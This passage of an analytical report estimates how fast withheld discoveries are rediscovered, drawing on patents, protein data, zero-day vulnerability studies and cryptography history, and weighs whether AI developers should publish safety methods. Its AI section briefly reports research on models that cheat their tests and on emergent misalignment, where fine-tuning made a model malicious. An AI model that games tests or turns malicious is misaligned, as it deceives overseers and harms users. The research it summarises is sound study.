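The mixture has about six times as many discoveries with five or more finders. A researcher who applied the Poisson formula to only the mixture's doublets and triplets would estimate μ at about 1.9 and conclude that 15% of possible discoveries have no finder, when the true figure is 53%. About 99% of the multiples come from the easy half, so they provide almost no information about the hard half. A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know which half its method belongs to, as the previous section's example with even odds of a two-month and a 30-month wait showed.

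A long tail could also mean that the finders influenced one another. Once one group makes progress, others may hear of it and join in, so what looks like five rediscoveries may partly be a series of leaks. Li and colleagues describe multiples as "not independent". They conclude that their result contradicts Merton's mathematics but supports his view that discoveries are inevitable. The shape of the tail can't establish inevitability, because it shows how many finders the multiples had but not what share of breakthroughs had only one.

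### Finding multiples in citations

The 624 multiples from citations would be the most useful of the four datasets if they were independent, because the method can cover all of science without decades of manual searching. Li and colleagues started from over 40 million journal articles and looked for papers that had displaced an older one. For each paper, they sorted later work into three groups. N_i papers cite the paper but none of its references, N_j papers cite both, and N_k papers cite only the references. The disruption index is:

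D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

The disruption index, D, is 1 if all later work cites only the new paper, and −1 if all later work cites the new paper together with its references. The researchers took 12,564 papers with a D above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiples, reasoning that all had replaced the same older work.

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix displaced an incorrect triple-helix model of DNA by Pauling and Corey. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same model and proposed the double helix independently. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model, so part of this multiple discovery was, in this report's terms, a leak.

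The method doesn't check whether the finders knew of each other's work, and it doesn't seem to limit the time between their papers. The displaced paper can be decades old, as when Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaotic flow displaced one from 1916. Two papers could displace the same article twenty years apart, and the second author could have read the first. Li and colleagues describe Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of computation as independent alternatives, but elsewhere they give Turing's paper as an example of one that displaced Church's.

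The main evidence offered that displacement happens within a single research problem is that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. This is an easy test to pass because scientists mostly cite work in their own field.

The disruption index can also miss true multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that if two papers announce the same breakthrough and one cites the other, that citation can change the index from 1 to −1. Authors who learn of a simultaneous discovery often acknowledge it, so a filter that requires a high disruption index may remove some of the best-documented cases. Kim and colleagues built a different measure and looked at the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the disruption index. All ten were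 connected to a simultaneous breakthrough. In some cases several papers had reached the same conclusion independently, but in others the same authors had published one study as two papers, which is not rediscovery.

Citation methods can err in both directions, and nobody has measured which error is larger. They are weaker evidence that the finders worked independently than that some discoveries attract far more finders than others.

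### Counting against a full record

To measure how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers need a record of all the discoveries in a field, including those made only once. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has something close to this. Biologists who have worked out a structure normally submit it to the Protein Data Bank, and the submission usually stays confidential until they publish. Researchers can therefore use the database to identify cases where two teams completed similar work before either could read the other's paper.

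In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used submissions from 1999 to 2017. According to Clancy, they found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. This figure may be too high because they also counted teams working on closely related proteins. It may be too low because teams that gave up when a competitor published never submitted anything. The undercount could be large if many teams abandon their work early.

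A much older survey points to a similar rate. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about being "anticipated", or scooped. 63% said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, US law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. It issued 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, which puts simultaneous invention at about 0.02%, even if every decision involved a true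 multiple. This probably greatly underestimates how often inventors have the same idea, because an interference required two formal claims to nearly the same thing at nearly the same time, so the figures leave out anyone who had the idea but never applied for a patent.

Clancy estimates the chance of eventual rediscovery from the risk of being scooped during a project, assuming that this risk stays constant. By this estimate, most ideas would go at least 20 years without anyone else publishing them. If a project takes a year and the risk is 2% to 3%, the chance of this is 54% to 67%. If the project takes two years, the chance is 74% to 82%.

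### What publication hides

People rarely keep looking for a discovery that is already public, so all of these figures underestimate how often others would have made the same discoveries without publication. Clancy reports two attempts to avoid this problem using patents.

Around 2000, the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months. Before that, it had often kept them private until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues found that earlier disclosure reduced later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5% to 15%. If those applications were real reinventions, some inventors had been repeating work only because they couldn't see it, but earlier disclosure prevented only a small share of the reinventions.

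The second uses patent rejections. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, about 14% later led the patent office to reject someone else's application for lack of novelty. Many of those rejections concerned only part of an application, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents were reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on this number. Inventors who searched the records and gave up would make it too low, while applicants who copied a known invention and hoped to get it past the examiner would make it too high.

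Published work does not always reach the people who could use it. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces one family of mathematical models through many fields. Scientists had rediscovered the branching process, a model of how populations grow or die out, at least six times since the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1965, Derek de Solla Price discovered a statistical pattern in how often papers are cited, and others rediscovered it in 1997 and 1998. The rediscoverers mostly worked in separate fields and did not read one another's work. Rival AI developers watch each other far more closely, so these cases are a poor guide to rediscovery among them.

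War and politics have sometimes cut scientists off from each other's work for years. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less similar every year until the war ended. The titles should have stayed about as similar as before if both sides had been rediscovering the same things. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. The mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could solve, then learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

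This suggests that isolated groups tend to choose different problems, which lowers the rediscovery rate. If AI developers stopped publishing, they might also start to work on different problems, and each would take longer to find what the others had. But the comparison is loose, because developers who sell similar products have much stronger reasons to work on the same problems than mathematicians in Moscow and Princeton did.

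### What counts as the same discovery

Two discoveries listed as the same may match only loosely. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that the supposed simultaneous discovery of energy conservation was really the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others soon put the theory together. Mathematics has clearer cases because theorems are easier to compare than theories, but even there the match is often imperfect. For example, a central theorem about the greatest flow through a network appeared in a 1954 report by Ford and Fulkerson, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in 1956.

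Counting loose matches inflates a historian's tally of multiple discoveries, but a developer worried about leakage may be right to count them. A rival that finds a different method with the same effect on its models gains little from reading about the original, even though the two methods are not the same discovery. Strict measures such as patent interferences therefore understate how often rivals would have found a substitute. A restricted version like Kotzig's would reduce marginal leakage only in the cases it covers.

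The rate can also change suddenly when someone publishes what Whitty calls an "unlocking idea", one that makes others possible. In 2005, three mathematicians made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers that ended a stalemate of almost 20 years. Yitang Zhang and James Maynard then independently made major advances on the problem in 2013. An estimate of k from before 2005 would have been far too low for the years after it. If a safety method is an unlocking idea, publishing it may also let rivals find other methods sooner, and the formula for a single method leaves that out.

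Whitty also suggests that discoveries that need very heavy mathematical machinery are less likely to be made more than once, because the few people who can use it tend to coordinate their work. Few groups have the resources to train a frontier AI model either, but the leading developers are competitors and have more reason to duplicate one another's work.

### Important discoveries

The figures so far count all discoveries equally, though most are minor. Average leakage depends on whether the most valuable methods also take the longest to rediscover. Structural biology provides some evidence that valuable discoveries are found sooner. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts available before work on it began. More teams worked on the proteins with the best prospects, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as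 many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several independent teams received 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for the others.

As an illustration, Clancy supposes that the chance of being scooped on an important paper might be 10% a year, instead of 2% or 3%. The chance that nobody else would make the discovery within 20 years then falls to 12%.

Even this higher rate does little to reduce leakage over the periods that matter in AI. If rivals could rebuild a method in three months and it will be useful for 24, the gross leakage is 21 months of use. At a 2.9% chance of rediscovery each year, the average wait is about 34 years and the marginal leakage is 20.3 months. At 10%, the wait is about nine and a half years and the marginal leakage is 18.7 months. Halving the leakage would require an average wait of about 18 months, or a 49% chance of rediscovery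 each year. These rates are for rediscovery by anyone else, so the chance for a particular rival is lower still.

Rates from academic science don't apply directly to AI developers, because a few companies now have large teams working on similar problems, and a project may take them weeks instead of years. Cases among AI developers are a better guide to their rediscovery rate, as are methods deliberately kept secret, such as codes and software flaws, to how long rediscovery takes. But anyone who argues that rivals would soon have found a method anyway is claiming a rate several times higher than the one Clancy imagines for important papers.

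The claim that rivals would have found a method anyway is most plausible when the method's value is obvious in advance. Clancy thinks ideas that turn out to be unexpectedly important are the least likely to be discovered twice, because few people are looking for them. A safety method may well be one of these ideas if its inventors were trying to make a model safer and found by accident that the method also made it more capable. Rivals would have had little reason to look for the method, and they would learn both how it works and why it is useful to them from a paper that reports the capability gain.

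## How long withheld discoveries stayed unknown to others

Secrets that later came out are better evidence of waiting times than lists of multiple independent discoveries, because other people kept looking while the first finder stayed quiet. Historians can measure the wait required for the leakage calculation, which is the time between the first discovery and an outsider's independent one.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out discoveries that governments and companies still keep secret, some of which have probably gone decades without being rediscovered.

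The largest records of withheld discoveries concern software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that let an outsider manipulate the computer running it. An attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret, because the software's maker will fix it once it finds out. Security specialists call a flaw with no public fix a zero-day.

### A private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analysed the records of an anonymous group, which it calls BUSBY, that writes exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and, for most of them, give the date BUSBY found the flaw.

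By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 public, and BUSBY had disclosed another eight itself. Another 66 were still secret and worked on current software. Of the remaining 58, 13 were in products that nobody maintained any more, 21 had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code without noticing the flaw, and 24 had an uncertain status.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long an exploit stays secret on average, using 127 exploits with known starting dates. Outsiders had exposed 63 of them, and the other 64 were still secret, which makes them censored cases. Assuming a constant rate of exposure, Ablon and Bogart divided the 63 exposures by the total time under observation, about 434 years, including the time the 64 secret exploits had lasted so far. This gives a rate of 14.5% a year and an average wait of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Judging by the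 study's year-by-year table, averaging only the 63 exposed cases would have given roughly 2.3 years, a third of the correct figure.

The study's other main finding is that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. As a constant yearly chance, this implies an average wait of about 17 years, much longer than the 6.9 years. The two figures measure different things. Ablon and Bogart got the 5.7% by imagining an owner who checks the stockpile once a year and discards whatever has become public, then taking the median of the yearly shares discarded. The median doesn't reflect the worst years, and the share varied widely, with a standard deviation (6.8 percentage points) larger than the median. The stockpile also included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when code was rewritten, neither of which could count as rediscoveries. Many of the flaws were also old,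 and outsiders found old flaws less often than new ones.

The survival estimate is the better guide for a developer asking how soon others will find one new method, but the choice of estimate makes little difference to the leakage. In the earlier example of a method that takes three months to rebuild and stays useful for 24, publication gives rivals 17.9 more months of use if the wait is 6.9 years and 19.7 if it is 17 years.

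Outsiders exposed 26 of the 127 exploits, about 21%, in the first year after BUSBY found the flaws. The yearly table implies a rate of about 23% in that year and 11% a year afterwards. The numbers are small, and Ablon and Bogart judged a constant rate to be a reasonable fit, but a mixture of easy and hard discoveries would produce the same drop. Flaws that survived the first year lasted nearly nine more years on average. This fits the earlier example, where six months without rediscovery made a long wait more likely.

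BUSBY's records show only when a flaw became public, so they would not include a discovery of the same flaw that a foreign intelligence agency kept secret. Ablon and Bogart had no data on such overlap, so they used public discovery as a stand-in, and they call the assumption behind it weak. Leaving out secret discoveries makes the average time until anyone else finds a flaw look too long, but the time until one particular adversary finds it could still be much longer than 6.9 years.

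### Flaws reported to their makers

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected bug reports for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties reported it independently. They included only high- and critical-severity flaws, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity ones.

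| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, 6.9% of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within one month, 9.5% within three and 10.2% within a year. In Android, 13.9% were rediscovered within one month and 20.2% within three.

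People rarely report a flaw after its maker has published a repair, so the count of rediscoveries stops early, and a flaw that nobody else finds within a month may not be a hard one. If outsiders had kept finding Chrome flaws at the first month's pace, they would have found more than half of them within a year. The records do not show how much of the slowdown after the first month came from repairs and how much from finders running out of easy flaws.

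A person affiliated with OpenSSL said the time between report and repair may be as short as seven days for some open-source projects. Some rediscoveries also go unrecorded. Two groups found the serious OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. So the 3.5% figure for OpenSSL is probably much too low.

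Mistakes can also inflate rediscovery rates. In July 2017, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported that independent parties found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. Some of the Chrome duplicates turned out to be two reports from the same person or from the same automated testing system at Google. After checking the records by hand, the researchers lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. They also dropped a thought experiment suggesting that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

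### Why the two studies disagree

Over a year, the two studies roughly agree, although Herr and colleagues called the gap between their range of 10.8% to 21.9% and RAND's 5.8% striking. The 5.8% describes a stockpile of mixed ages, while their figures follow each flaw from its first report. The closest RAND equivalent is the share exposed in the first year, which is 21% of the 127 exploits and still about 13% if we count all 207, including those with uncertain or missing dates.

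The estimates still differ over shorter periods. Herr and colleagues found that most rediscoveries happened within a month, and the true pace was probably faster because repairs cut their count short. RAND's rediscovery figure for 90 days is under 1%, though it too is a median for a mixed stockpile.

At least some of this difference is probably real, because the people searching were different. Many outsiders hunt for flaws in Chrome, and some earn rewards for reporting them. Google also searches it by fuzzing, an automated method that feeds a program junk data until it crashes. BUSBY worked for customers who wanted secret flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public searchers look for different flaws and use different techniques, since fuzzing often finds different flaws than people find by reading the code.

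The most serious software flaws may take longer to rediscover. Bugcrowd, which connects software makers with people who look for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been found more than once, against 28.1% in the next tier and 25.8% in the one below. This runs against the evidence from protein structures, where more teams worked on the most promising projects. Severe flaws may be harder to find, or software makers may repair them faster, which leaves less time for a second report. If the first explanation is right, the most important discoveries also take the longest to repeat, and average leakage is highest in that case.

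### Decisions to disclose

Governments need these rates because their intelligence agencies collect zero-days. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw for spying and law enforcement or tell the software's maker about it. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions they consider, including how likely someone else is to discover the flaw. If an adversary finds it while the government stays silent, the government's own citizens are open to attack.

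Ablon and Bogart describe two extremes, in which the government should disclose all its flaws if adversaries hold nearly the same ones and keep its stockpile if they hold almost none of them. They do not think their own low rediscovery rate settles the matter, because some people argue that any chance of rediscovery is too high when the harm could be severe. Herr and colleagues show how much the rate matters with the 287 serious Android flaws recorded in 2016. Other parties would have found about 17 of them at a 6% rediscovery rate and 63 at 21.9%.

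Fast rediscovery is also an argument for disclosing software flaws, but for a different reason. An agency that keeps a flaw secret puts people at risk. Once the agency discloses it, the maker can repair it, and the flaw gradually loses its value to attackers. A published safety method, however, stays useful to rivals. Daniel also asked whether the government could use a flaw for a short time before disclosing it. A developer can similarly use a safety method privately for some months before publishing it.

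A claim that rivals would have found a discovery anyway also has to include a time frame. In the same records, Ablon and Bogart found a 40% overlap over 14 years, 5.76% over one year and 0.87% over 90 days, and they warn that people can support almost any view by choosing the interval.

Theft can also expose a secret. Herr and colleagues mention the Shadow Brokers, who released hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A flaw that one of these tools exploited made the WannaCry worm possible in 2017. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not think any of their exploits had become public through leaks or customers' use, although they could not see what their customers did.

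### How many people are looking

Some discoveries have so many people working toward them that secrecy delays others by only weeks. In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split, physicists in several countries began to ask whether the split released enough neutrons to cause a chain reaction. In March, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working at Columbia University in New York, found that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. He had been urging colleagues to keep such results from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined to withhold its results and published the same finding that month.

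Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, stayed secret for about 16 years. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the outputs to work out the key. By 1974, IBM researchers knew of the attack and were designing a cipher to resist it, which the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. IBM consulted the NSA and kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, presented it publicly in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about it all along.

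Few people outside governments studied ciphers seriously in 1974, but the academic field grew a great deal over the next 16 years, so the rediscovery rate probably rose too. The rate for an AI method could rise much faster, since companies can move large teams onto a problem within weeks.

Better tools can raise the rediscovery rate, as more people can. Herr and colleagues note that when a testing tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it too. AI models that anyone can rent could have the same effect, because many searchers would be using the same few systems. They would also let less skilled people examine code that once needed specialists like BUSBY's. Both vulnerability datasets end by 2017, before AI systems were good at finding serious flaws, so their rates may be too low for today's software, though by how much is unclear.

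In 2025, Google said that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, had discovered one in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google's security analysts had given the agent clues from monitoring those attackers, so the rediscovery wasn't fully independent, and a single case can't provide a rate. But it suggests that competing AI laboratories may rediscover each other's findings more often if they hand more of their research to similar models.

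### Knowing that an answer exists

Knowing that a problem has a solution changes how people search for it. Ablon and Bogart report that experienced exploit developers need only a hint that a flaw exists in a particular piece of code to find it. Many researchers avoid even hypothetical remarks for this reason. After investigators learned that the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, had used flaws in how computers handle fonts, so many people looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class.

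However, a known flaw doesn't always lead searchers to others nearby. BUSBY had 24 exploits for flaws that were very close in the code to publicly known ones. Outsiders had found 13 of the 24, and the status of two was uncertain. The other nine had remained secret even though repairs had drawn attention to the same part of the program.

The history of public-key cryptography shows how much it can help to know what to look for. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret paper that they did not need to. He had no practical method, and his colleagues spent more than three years looking for one. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening,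 with a method that relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

None of this was public until 1997. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California published the general idea and a method of key agreement like Williamson's. By April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found a system like Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials.

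So outside researchers took nearly seven years to publish Ellis's idea, two to match Williamson's method and about three and a half to match Cocks's. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was the first to find Ellis's idea independently, before anyone had published it. In 1974, less than five years after Ellis, he thought of a weaker way for two people to agree on a key in public.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found RSA only about five months after Diffie and Hellman published. They knew what kind of system they were looking for and had good reason to think it existed. Without that paper, Cocks's system could have stayed unknown to others for much longer. Similarly, an AI developer's paper that sets out a goal may bring a rival closer to a method even if it leaves the method out. This history also makes it harder to measure how long rediscovery takes, because the search for RSA began in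 earnest only after Diffie and Hellman published the question.

Withholding research can itself reveal that the research is important. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 he looked through foreign journals for responses to this work and found that articles on fission had almost disappeared. American physicists had agreed to withhold them, and Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly trying to build a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet effort. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research the year before. Flyorov could not learn how to build a bomb from missing articles, but he had worked out that other countries thought the problem worth their best physicists' time.

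A developer that suddenly stops publishing on one topic could give its rivals a similar signal. A company that publishes little on any topic gives away less by withholding one more method. This is a reason to decide early what kinds of work to keep private, before a promising result makes the change conspicuous.

Rivals who know that something is being withheld can also guess wrong about what it is. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables inside the Data Encryption Standard, and many outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the cipher. The design actually protected it against differential cryptanalysis. Despite years of suspicion, no outsider published that attack before 1990.

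### When a wrong result closes the path

Researchers may also stop searching because someone seems to have shown that there is nothing to find. To get a chain reaction in natural uranium, physicists needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia measured how many neutrons graphite absorbed and found that pure graphite could work. Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Fermi's team started the first reactor, which used graphite, in Chicago in December 1942.

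In Germany, Walther Bothe, a leading experimental physicist, measured graphite himself and reported in early 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. His sample was probably impure. Boron is hard to remove from graphite, and it absorbs neutrons so strongly that a trace can spoil the result. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Most of it came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies attacked repeatedly. Germany still had no working reactor when the war ended in 1945, five years after the Columbia measurements, so this is a censored case.

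Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected impurities and showed that purer graphite would work better, but army officials thought that purifying enough of it would cost too much. The German project also had far less money and fewer people than the American one. Even so, if Columbia had published its figure, the Germans would have had strong reason to doubt Bothe's result and reconsider the cost.

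A rival that has tried a method and given up is no longer looking for it, so its rediscovery rate may be close to zero, however talented or numerous its researchers are. Those researchers may already have most of what they need, so a paper reporting that the method works could help them more than it would help a company that has never tried it. The developer deciding whether to publish will often not know that such a rival exists, because companies seldom announce their failed experiments.

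## Parallel invention among AI developers

The leading AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, and in several cases two teams have released the same method within weeks or months of each other. These cases seem to support the claim that rivals would soon have found a method anyway, but only if the second team worked without help from the first.

### Safety methods that appeared twice

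A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition: the model holds more concepts than it has numbers, with each concept spread over a particular combination of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for these combinations, called features. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the original numbers from that sum. Training minimises:

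loss = rebuilding error + α × total strength of the features used

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models and found features that were easier to interpret than the individual numbers in those activations. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the same technique worked on a one-layer model.

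The two teams had a common starting point and had been in contact. Anthropic published a paper on superposition in September 2022. Motivated by those results, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, showed in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a very simple autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments on the report. Bricken later replicated the work at Anthropic and became the first author of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper. Cunningham's team built on Conjecture's report, included one of its authors, and thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper, for feedback on drafts.

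Inoculation prompting is used when training data teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad habit, then remove it after training. Because the instruction already produces the habit, training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. The trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on code that cheats its tests, with prompts that asked for code that passes only those tests. The model cheated less and could still program. Wichers and colleagues point out that better supervision of training can be expensive,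 so a method that works with flawed data also has commercial value.

The two teams released their papers on the same day in October 2025. According to their joint post, *Inoculation prompting*, they learned of each other's work too late to merge the projects but early enough to agree on a name and a release date. The release dates therefore don't show how far apart the discoveries were. A third paper, by Azarbal and colleagues, applied the idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time, but it shouldn't be counted as a third discovery because it shares three authors with the Wichers paper, including Wichers.

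Both teams also drew on a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues that described emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That control experiment was already a form of inoculation prompting. Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, who co-wrote the Betley paper, went on to write the Tan paper.

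Research on emergent misalignment led to another case of near-parallel invention. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. Researchers can find one by taking the model's average activations when it is prompted to show the trait and subtracting the average when it is prompted to suppress it. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure needs only a plain description of the trait, and that an early blog post had already demonstrated this kind of steering.

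A team at OpenAI published its work on persona features in June 2025, and researchers working with Anthropic published persona vectors in July. OpenAI's team used a sparse autoencoder to find which features grew stronger as a model became malicious, while Anthropic's compared prompts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary and reports that both groups confirmed by steering that the directions they had found cause the behaviour. Either result would have given a rival most of what it could get from the other. OpenAI's method also relied on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and others had published work on two years earlier, so openness about one method made the next easier for a rival to find.

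### Capability methods that appeared twice

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and each step of a large model is slow. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them all at once. If the small model gives a drafted word probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the large model accepts the word with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the word, it picks another from those to which it gives a higher probability than the small model does, in proportion to the difference. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.3, for example, it accepts the word 60% of the time. The word then appears with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as if the large model had worked alone.

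*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), published at Google in November 2022, reported that speculative decoding made one model two to three times as fast. In February 2023, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) reported a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on one of DeepMind's models. Both papers described their sampling scheme as novel, but they used the same acceptance rule, so the method was undoubtedly the same.

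Google and DeepMind's work on speculative decoding is poor evidence about rivals, though, because both belonged to Alphabet and merged their AI research two months after DeepMind's paper. Google researchers had also co-written a 2018 paper on Blockwise Parallel Decoding, which *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the initial attempt at speculative decoding. DeepMind's team had two months to read Google's paper, but it probably began testing on a model with 70 billion parameters before that paper came out.

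The best-known case concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning, but it withheld the details of the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

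Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 in the same week of January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Both published papers reporting that a simple method worked. They rewarded correct final answers, without the elaborate search through possible solutions that many outsiders had expected. Neither could have copied the other's paper, so they are the most convincing independent pair here, although both companies had seen o1.

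The four months could overstate or understate the rediscovery time. DeepSeek previewed its model on 20 November, about ten weeks after o1-preview. It had published a reinforcement learning method for maths problems in February 2024 and later used it to train R1, so part of its work was done before o1 appeared. But OpenAI had its method before it released o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which staff had connected with progress on maths problems. If o1 came out of that project, R1 followed the discovery by at least 14 months.

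The choice of starting date strongly affects the leakage estimate. Suppose a rival needs three months to rebuild a published method, and the method stays useful for two years. Publication then gives the rival 1.9 extra months of use if it would have taken four months on average to find the method independently, and 8.8 extra months if it would have taken 14.

R1 also didn't bring DeepSeek level with the leaders, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compared models on a set of unusual programming tasks. The paper found that more than a year passed before an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3, matched GPT-4. Rivals also took more than a year to match some visible advances. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and OpenAI did not offer a model that could do so until April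 2025. OpenAI may have thought the feature too expensive to match sooner, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to copy something or has chosen not to.

### How independent the second teams were

The table puts the five cases side by side.

| Method | First | Second | Gap | Shared ancestor | Could the second team have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | A few weeks | Anthropic's superposition paper and Conjecture's report, 2022 | Yes, the teams were in contact |
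| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues, October 2025 | Wichers and colleagues, October 2025 | None, by arrangement | Emergent misalignment paper, February 2025 | Yes, before either team published |
| Persona features | OpenAI, June 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 | Five to six weeks | Emergent misalignment paper, February 2025 | Yes, from OpenAI's paper |
| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, November 2022 | Chen and colleagues, February 2023 | About two months | Blockwise Parallel Decoding, 2018 | Yes, from the paper or from colleagues |
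| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | About four months | Published work on reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning | They knew the product but had no paper on the method |

We can't rule out that the second team knew something useful about the first team's work in any of the five cases. Contact between teams doesn't prove copying, and the teams that worked on sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting probably all had their own results well before they published. But we can't use these cases to estimate the rediscovery rate, which assumes the second team had no such help.

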